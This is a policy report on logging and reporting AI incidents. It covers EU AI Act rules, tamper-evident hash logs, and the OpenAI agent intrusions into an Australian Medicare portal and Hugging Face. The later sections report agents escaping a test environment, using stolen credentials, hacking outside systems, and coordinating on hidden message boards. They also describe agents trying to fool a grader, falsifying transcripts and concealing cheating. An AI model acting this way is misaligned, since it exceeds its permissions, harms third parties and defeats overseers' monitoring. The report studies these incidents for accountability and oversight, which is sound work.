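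In practice, the early start may achieve little. The article that defines high-risk systems is among the postponed provisions. The amended act also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could then keep selling the same model for years without meeting the logging rules. Tools meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but vendors will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

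### From a complaint to an incident report

Suppose a Danish company starts selling a new CV-screening system in January 2028, after the logging rules apply, and a Dutch retailer uses it. On 3 March, Marta, who has ten years' experience and a 14-month gap for maternity leave, applies to be a store manager. The retailer rejects her that evening. On 20 April, she complains to the retailer that the system discriminated against her, and someone there looks up her application.

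| Time on 3 March | Log entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Application 88213 received, with a reference to the stored CV | Which document did the system assess? |
| 14:02:13 | CV converted to data; 14-month employment gap marked | Did the system read the CV correctly? |
| 14:02:14 | Score 41, cut-off 50, model version 3.2 | Which version and which settings led to the rejection? |
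| 14:02:15 | Application placed on the "reject" list | Did the system recommend or decide? |
| 17:30:40 | Recruiter R7 approved 212 rejections, 38 seconds after opening the list | Did a person review the case? |

A log of model inputs and outputs would omit an entry like the final one. The recruiter spent less than a fifth of a second on each applicant, so the retailer can hardly claim that a human made the decision.

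Marta's entries alone don't prove discrimination, because a man with the same gap might have received the same score. The investigator therefore compares everyone who applied since the retailer installed version 3.2 on 10 February. The system passed 360 of 2,000 women (18%) and 600 of 2,000 men (30%). Under the previous version, it passed 29% of women and 30% of men. The model version is the most useful field here, because without it the investigator could not connect the change to the update.

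The comparison also requires information on applicants' sex, which the screening log may not contain. A complaint about ethnicity would be even harder to investigate, because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The amended AI Act allows companies to process this data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

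This pattern probably makes the case reportable. The act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits this to significant interference with those rights "on a large scale", and gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. One unfair rejection might not qualify. A company that kept only the logs of individual complaints would not find out that it had a larger problem to report.

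The retailer finds the pattern on 28 April and must inform the vendor immediately. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the draft guidance, the retailer must report the incident itself if the vendor does not respond within 24 hours. Otherwise, the vendor reports to the Dutch authority.

Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Here the 15 days end on 13 May. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if necessary to meet the deadline.

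The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which can mean that one company's unlawful practice is harming people in at least three EU countries at once. If the vendor's own records show that version 3.2 is rejecting women in Germany and Sweden as well, the deadline could be 30 April instead. The logs may determine both how fast the vendor has to report and what it can put in the report.

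The vendor will want to withdraw version 3.2 at once, but before informing the authorities it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among the alterations to consider. The safest course is to file a short first report, preserve a copy of version 3.2 and its logs, and then replace that version. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and must inform the public bodies responsible for fundamental rights.

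Finding the fault did not have to wait for Marta. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale according to a written plan. The Commission must publish a template for that plan by 2 September 2027. Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends tracking indicators of a system's behaviour and raising automatic alerts when they change, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. A weekly comparison of pass rates would probably have exposed the fault in February. Companies can also search old logs for conduct that nobody noticed at the time, as OpenAI did with the stored runs of its agents.

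### How to make later changes detectable

Suppose a manager at the retailer reads Marta's complaint and changes "38 seconds" in the last entry to "38 minutes". In an ordinary database, an administrator could do this without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log would let others detect the edit, though it would not prevent it.

Such logs rely on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte code, however long the data is. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same code.

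The simplest design is a chain:

1. The system writes entry 1 and calculates its hash.
2. It includes that hash in entry 2, then calculates the hash of the whole of entry 2.
3. It includes the hash of entry 2 in entry 3, and continues in this way.

If the manager edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. He could update that copy, but this would change the hash of entry 3 and break the link to entry 4. To hide the edit, he has to recalculate every later entry. A computer can do this quickly, so a chain that stays entirely inside the company offers little protection against tampering by the company.

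The remedy is to send the latest hash every evening to someone outside, such as a regulator. Each day's hash depends on all the entries before it. If the manager rewrites the March entries in April, the recalculated chain will no longer produce the hash that the regulator received on 3 March.

Checking one record in a long chain is slow because the verifier has to process every entry between that record and the published hash. A hash tree solves this problem. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the system hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 524,288 hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, only the top hash remains, and the company publishes it.

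To prove that Marta's record is in the log, the company gives the verifier the record, its position, and 20 hashes. One is the hash paired with her record's hash at the bottom of the tree, and the rest come from the levels above. The verifier hashes her record, joins the result to its partner, hashes the pair, and repeats the last two steps at each level up. If the final result equals the published top hash, the record is the same one the company logged. The 20 hashes total only 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and the verifier doesn't need to see any of the other 1,048,575 records.

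Major web browsers already rely on public logs built with hash trees to expose fraudulent security certificates for websites. As with those logs, everyone must be able to see the same top hash. Otherwise, a company could keep two different logs and send the top hash of one to the regulator and the top hash of the other to an auditor, and each log would pass its own check.

Tamper-evident logs have important limits. Entries can still be changed between when the system writes them and the next publication, so frequent publication is better. The hashes can prove that a record is missing but cannot restore it. They also do not protect against entries that were false when the system wrote them. If the software recorded a false "38 minutes", the tree would preserve that figure. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to deal with falsified agent records, a problem that hashing would not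 have solved.

The most serious omission is an event that the system never logged. If the vendor did not program the tool to record how long recruiters spend on a list, even a verified log will not show it. Numbering the entries reveals missing entries, but not events that were never logged. An investigator can compare the log with records that other parties hold, such as the rejection email in Marta's inbox. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running, could also show that the company was using the approved logging software.

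Because Article 12 does not address tampering, a provider could arguably comply by keeping its logs in an ordinary editable file. A standard could improve on this by having providers publish a 32-byte hash of the log each day, which would cost almost nothing.

### Agents that act across several companies

The retailer's system works mostly in one place, but an AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with tools, may leave traces in many. Suppose the retailer replaces its screening tool with a recruiting agent that runs on one company's model and another's cloud servers. The agent searches a professional network for candidates, requests reports from a background-check service, and arranges interviews through the candidates' own scheduling agents. If it rejects someone because of a false criminal record, the evidence is spread over half a dozen logs with different formats, clocks and account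 numbers.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed combining agent identifiers with activity logs. An agent presents its identifier whenever it contacts a website or another agent. The identifier can link to information about the agent's operator, model and permissions. A cryptographic signature would let the receiving service check that the operator issued the identifier and that nobody copied it from another agent's message.

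The identifier becomes more useful if each service records it beside the agent's request. The retailer could also create a number for the task, which the agent would pass on to every service it contacts. An investigator could then ask the background-check company for all entries with that task number and arrange them in order with the retailer's own. The companies could keep their logs in separate databases and would only have to agree on a few common fields and on who can request the logs.

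The attack on Hugging Face shows why such a link would be useful. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The attack also shows the idea's main weakness, which is that agents that have escaped from a test environment, or that a criminal operates, are unlikely to present an accurate identifier. Services could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but some would then use stolen credentials or pretend to be people. Identifiers would be most useful for ordinary accidents involving operators that are not trying to hide.

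Cloud companies could keep some of these records, as they already do for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed 20 methods for governing AI systems in use and found that commercial technology for 15 of them was already in production. He adds that this assumes the deployer cooperates, and that none of the methods is adequate against a highly capable state. Customers who use models are also harder to track than those who train them. A training run involves one large customer for months, whereas software can send a model huge numbers of small requests. People who run openly available models on their own computers may leave no record with any cloud company.

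Even complete logs might record harm that the EU's incident rules don't cover. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that a single system causes each incident. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without any agreement between the sellers. The draft covers indirect causes, so a chain of errors through several agents could qualify. But the test is generally whether the harm would have occurred without the system. If removing any one of ten pricing algorithms would not change the result, none would meet that test. Shared activity records would let a regulator reconstruct the interaction, but the guidance would also have to specify who must report it.

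An operator that shuts down an AI agent in an emergency may erase its working memory, along with the best evidence of what went wrong. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified what the operator must preserve afterwards.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

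Keeping more records makes it easier to investigate an incident, but it also creates a larger store of sensitive information. Marta's log could reveal that she took maternity leave, and a general-purpose assistant's logs may contain medical questions, legal problems and private messages. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs. Thieves, curious employees and the police may want the data, and people may stop asking an assistant about sensitive subjects if they expect their questions to be kept.

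The AI Act does not override data protection law, which requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is therefore an awkward compromise. If Marta had complained in October, seven months after her rejection, the retailer could already have lawfully deleted the evidence, but someone who asked a chatbot about an illness may find six months far too long.

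Companies can ease the conflict by keeping the facts about an interaction longer than its content. The retailer could keep the model version, score, cut-off and review time for several years, under a code instead of Marta's name, and delete her CV much sooner. It could allow only a few employees to link the code to her identity, and log each time they did so. If someone complained, it would suspend deletion of the relevant records. However, an investigator who arrives after the CV is deleted may know which version rejected Marta but be unable to run her CV through it again.

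To make personal data deletable without breaking the chain of a tamper-evident log, companies usually store the data outside the log, encrypted with a separate key for each person, and log only a hash of the encrypted data. Destroying a person's key makes their data unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Hashing the unencrypted data directly would be less safe when the data is short or predictable. Anyone can hash every possible date of birth and look for a match, so engineers add a random number to the data before hashing it.

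Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting who reads a log than for not keeping one. The vendor may reasonably worry that a competitor could learn how its scoring works from thousands of inputs and outputs. A regulator bound by confidentiality can inspect the entries on the company's premises, and a hash tree lets the company disclose one record and prove it is genuine without revealing the rest. An applicant's lawyer will still see less than the regulator, and so has to rely on the regulator to examine the relevant entries.

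Storage cost is the weakest objection, at least for text. If the screening system handles a million applications a year and logs 5 kilobytes about each, it produces only 5 gigabytes. Agents produce far more, and a company with a million runs a day at 2 megabytes each would accumulate about 366 terabytes in six months. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing that would cost about $7,300 a month, which is very little for a business of that size. Video from biometric systems would be much more expensive to store. For most systems, the larger costs are likely to be securing the logs and paying people to examine them.

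## How OpenAI found and reported its agent's entry into a Medicare portal

Storing records of an AI agent's runs is cheap, but a company learns nothing from them until someone examines them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had kept transcripts of its agents' runs, but it took nearly eight weeks to discover the intrusion and another four to tell the agency. According to *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* in The Business Times, this was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

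The portal provides aggregate statistics, mostly to researchers, and does not hold individual patients' records. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the event at length. The company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published figures, but when it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of the portal and kept looking there.

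### From the entry to the apology

Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in chronological order.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Time since previous event | Who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | | |
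| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 days | OpenAI, which was not checking for such conduct; Services Australia did not notice either |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 35½ hours | Services Australia, and OpenAI's choice of inbox |
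| 15 September | The staff confirm the vulnerability and inform the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 4 days | Services Australia |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion | 4 days | Australian officials |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 days | The government |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 5 days | OpenAI |

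The public learned of the intrusion 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 83 days to email an Australian agency. Australian officials then had the news for 14 days before the public learned of it, and it took nine of those days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days rather than 83 because it uses the US date of the entry, 18 June.

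It is less certain how OpenAI's 83 days divide between discovering the intrusion and reporting it. The documents show only that the company had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. If its staff found it a week before that date, they took 47 days to discover it and another 36 to report it.

### What the agent accessed

OpenAI and the government both say they have no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. OpenAI's description of what the agent obtained changed within three weeks. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The team had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. When the news broke on 24 September, a company spokesperson told Information Age that the information obtained included aggregate health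 statistics and internal file names. In its apology a few days later, OpenAI stated that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" and had run commands and written files.

The most important change concerns the credentials, because anyone with working login details may be able to get in again. A security officer who relied on the September email would have seen less reason to replace the portal's passwords. By the time of that email, OpenAI had spent at least 29 days checking its facts, but its account was still incomplete.

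The government's statements also needed correcting. Albanese said the agent had reached both public and non-public files and had found a way around repeated blocks. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But OpenAI said in its apology that a New South Wales crime statistics website had returned configuration data and operational logs. Agents had also retrieved configuration data and survey statistics from Victoria's health department that may not have been meant for the public. They had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

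Outsiders have little evidence to check either side's account against. The government ordered a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (its cyber intelligence agency), and a separate "rapid review" of how officials had responded. It published the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The most detailed public account of the intrusion therefore still comes from OpenAI, whose agent carried it out.

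### Searching old transcripts

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching earlier training and evaluation runs for similar conduct, and found the intrusion. The search covers billions of runs since November 2025. As a result, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

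The company uses its own models to read the transcripts, which amount to about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes). This takes about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. Storing the same data would cost about $1 million a month at 2 cents per gigabyte, about as much as two days of searching. A law that requires companies to keep transcripts but not to search them would therefore not cover the more expensive task.

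The intrusion might have stayed unknown without the search. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems, but Services Australia noticed nothing in the 83 days before the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it.

A late search can still leave the victim exposed for a long time, because the flaw the agent used remained available to anyone else who found it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between a vulnerability being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that measure, even a prompt email in August would have come far too late.

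Real-time monitoring of runs addresses this delay. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the June activity and alerted staff for urgent review. It has also blocked live internet access in these research environments, so models now see stored copies of web pages. It has paused tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models until it is confident in additional safeguards. An auditor could test the detection claim by running the current monitor on the June transcript and on transcripts of other intrusions that OpenAI had not used to design the monitor.

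What a search finds also depends on how thoroughly the company looks. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. That is useful evidence, but a regulator would need to know which runs Anthropic covered, whether it had deleted any, and how often its search method missed known cases.

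### What a reporting deadline would have changed

The legal deadlines in California, New York and the EU start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so they would have applied only to the part of OpenAI's delay that came after discovery. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, 57 days after the entry. California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Even a duty to report instantly would not have shortened the 54 days between the entry and its discovery.

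These deadlines may also discourage developers from searching their transcripts, since a thorough search can find a hundred incidents, each with its own deadline, and a developer that never searches has nothing to report. A rule could instead set a deadline for scanning each run. If OpenAI had been required to scan each run within seven days and report within three days of a discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 29 June. OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring during training and evaluation would bring SB 53 closer to such a rule.

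SB 53 probably would not have required a report. The act defines a critical safety incident by the harm or deception involved, so the definition could cover an unreleased model acting abroad. But nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and OpenAI has not described the model trying to deceive it. If the model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to consider the model in its confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those need not list individual intrusions. New York's law, which does not apply until January 2027, uses almost the same definition of a critical safety incident.

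The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a category that fits better. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. The five-day deadline would have been 17 August. But the code is voluntary, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI did not intend to put this model on the market, so it could have argued strongly that the EU's duties did not apply.

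A report under these rules might not have helped Australia either, because it would have gone to officials in California or Europe. Neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the only organisation that could repair the portal.

OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is defensible because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and an inaccurate report can mislead. But Services Australia had its own logs and could have investigated in parallel. Kwon conceded at the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

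### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI sent its notice to an email address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws, and staff checked that inbox once a day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the inbox also attracted hoaxes and that the agency could manage it better. The agency's security centre operates around the clock, but its analysts could not respond because nobody had passed the email on to them.

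Independent researchers normally use an inbox like this to report website flaws. OpenAI's case was different because its own agent had already exploited the flaw it was reporting. OpenAI explained in the email that its model was involved but described the matter as a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff began by confirming that the vulnerability existed. This took five days, including a weekend.

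OpenAI also had access to much more senior people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September, at least 20 days after the company recorded the intrusion, but did not mention it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. Calling the Australian Cyber Security Centre in August would probably have been more useful than either the meeting or the email, because the centre could have reached the agency's technical staff directly.

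A reporting law can easily fix part of this by naming a recipient that is always staffed and has the authority to alert others. For incidents that cross borders, governments would also need to agree on who forwards the warning. However, if Services Australia had opened the email within an hour, the 97 days would have been only about a day and a half shorter.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Six days after the email, and before the public knew about the intrusion, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish.

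Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the framework's three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, but intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have been on this third track. The Medicare intrusion would presumably have been too, which may explain why it was not among the six cases OpenAI published with the framework.

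Those six cases show what voluntary reporting can add to the law. In one, an unreleased model passed on unauthorised instructions during training to ignore OpenAI's orders and conceal cheating. In others, models hid mistakes from users or uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them. Most of SB 53's categories require an injury, but a voluntary report can include such behaviour whether or not it injures anyone. Lawmakers would need this sort of evidence to decide whether their thresholds are too high.

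But OpenAI chooses which cases to disclose. It cautioned that the six were not comprehensive and did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company had earlier chosen not to disclose that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and it acknowledged an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems only after others had reported it. The framework sets deadlines for other cases but not for those that affect outsiders most. The lack of a deadline is understandable for publication, since a victim may need time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it, but it is no reason to delay warning the victim privately.

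### Audits, deadlines and early access in Australia

The Australian parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August. On 12 October, the committee wrote to Albanese recommending that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted any company that trains models in Australia to let security agencies examine those models early, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

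On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review and announced plans for binding standards and a new AI safety regulator. Companies would have to manage serious risks, notify the government promptly of incidents, allow independent evaluation of their models, and publish safety frameworks, among other duties, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The review itself recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and it sets no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

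The committee's final report came later in November and made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists active risk monitoring, clear deadlines for incident reports, and independent evaluation and audits. Evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access". Someone with that access might have seen OpenAI's internal record of the intrusion in August and told Australia without waiting for the company's lawyers. To shorten the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the intrusion, the evaluators would also need permission and computing power to search transcripts themselves.

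Early access would have made less difference, because the committee recommends it only for companies that train frontier models in Australia. For companies that train elsewhere, the committee suggests evaluation through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would depend on foreign institutes having enough access and being willing to share their findings.

The committee would also bar regulators from using certain compulsory reports about unauthorised activity to penalise the company that filed them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. The protection could encourage earlier and franker reports, since a company would have less reason to spend weeks checking how each sentence might be used against it. It would have to be narrow, or a company could escape the consequences of weak safeguards by reporting quickly.

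None of these proposals is law yet. The government has promised its standards by the end of 2026 and is expected to introduce legislation in 2027, but has not decided how soon companies will have to report. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties over the Medicare intrusion. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

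The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent a model from causing harm. Unlike a reporting deadline, the offence could cover what a developer did before it discovered an incident. For example, a prosecutor could ask why a company gave an experimental model internet access without checking what the model did with it.

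## The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while searching old transcripts after the much larger attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Some got out, found working login details for Hugging Face, and by 11 July were breaking into its servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

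Eight days after that, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices. No law required this, so what the researchers could see and publish depended on terms OpenAI accepted. Their work is a test of how much outsiders can learn when a company opens its records voluntarily.

### Six days and seven questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions as well as their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether frontier AI systems could cause catastrophes. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR.

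The team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. They took no payment, but they accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth to analyse the records. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the benchmark contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

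The agreement did not allow the team to investigate the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. It also limited the team to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the team could not investigate either.

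OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the agreement. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report to the company. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know the investigators could object publicly.

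### What the agents were looking for

The investigation changed the explanation for the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators believed the agents wanted the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark would grade them.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions demand, which makes those tasks impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

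Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks. But they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping that files there would help them fool this grader. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

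The team's account suggests that, to prevent a similar attack, OpenAI should remove impossible tasks and stop agents from communicating through shared servers, as well as protect the answers better. Better protection might have been the main remedy if the agents had only been trying to get solutions.

The agents were also more organised than the first public accounts suggested. One agent with an unusually large computing budget issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the others. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their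 task.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual filters against cyberattacks switched off for the test. An incident report to California includes a "short and plain statement" of events, but it would not have had to explain these details.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

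An investigator who relies on a company's files needs to know whether important ones are missing. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method could easily miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. After the team pointed out the gap, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant dates that mentioned the message board. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, many of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.

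The team also had a copy of the board, which contained 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. When reassembled, the entries formed about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. If OpenAI had left out a large group of agents, many of these messages would have had no author in the collection. The team concluded that agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the board's messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

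A sample of 100 is fairly small. If the true share were 95%, chance could move the result by about four percentage points either way. The test could therefore have missed a few agents, but probably not a few hundred.

Auditors could use the same test wherever two systems record the same events separately. Here, however, OpenAI supplied both records. If someone had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages, the sample would not have revealed the removal. The test also provides little evidence about conversations outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on that server, but the team did not check this figure carefully.

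Agents could also have changed the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access that probably let them delete or edit messages, though the team found no sign that any had succeeded. A tamper-evident log, with its hashes stored outside the company, would have exposed changes to the earlier messages.

Hugging Face's records were more independent because OpenAI did not control them. The date Hugging Face gives for cutting off the agents' access matches the transcripts, in which agents noted that their login details had stopped working.

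### A missing model and unreliable readers

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented important experiments, such as giving the model a solvable task, or telling it plainly that outside systems were off limits, and seeing whether it still joined an attack. The transcripts only show what the agents did in one set of circumstances, so the team could not tell from them which small change would have stopped the agents, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

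There was also too much text for people to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the team checked what it could by hand.

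These agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen login details to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they described, so they may have made the agents seem better intentioned than they were.

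GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A future team could give the same transcripts to models from two other companies and have people examine where the models disagree. This would cost more, and the developer would have to let a competitor's model read its confidential records.

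The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the team found was an obvious test, but the team could not rule out subtler cases.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Identifying it would help show whether OpenAI's own controls played any part in ending the attack. OpenAI was running the agents, so it was in a much better position to find out than they were.

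### Were the investigators independent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They point out that OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and supplied more data when they asked. The company also raised their text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The resulting report contains much that a company would prefer not to publish.

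Critics object to what the terms left out. Mission Local notes that the investigation covered events only from 26 June, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the site that the researchers had done a good job but said almost nothing about OpenAI's "organizational failures". He wanted to know what the company knew, when, and why it carried on.

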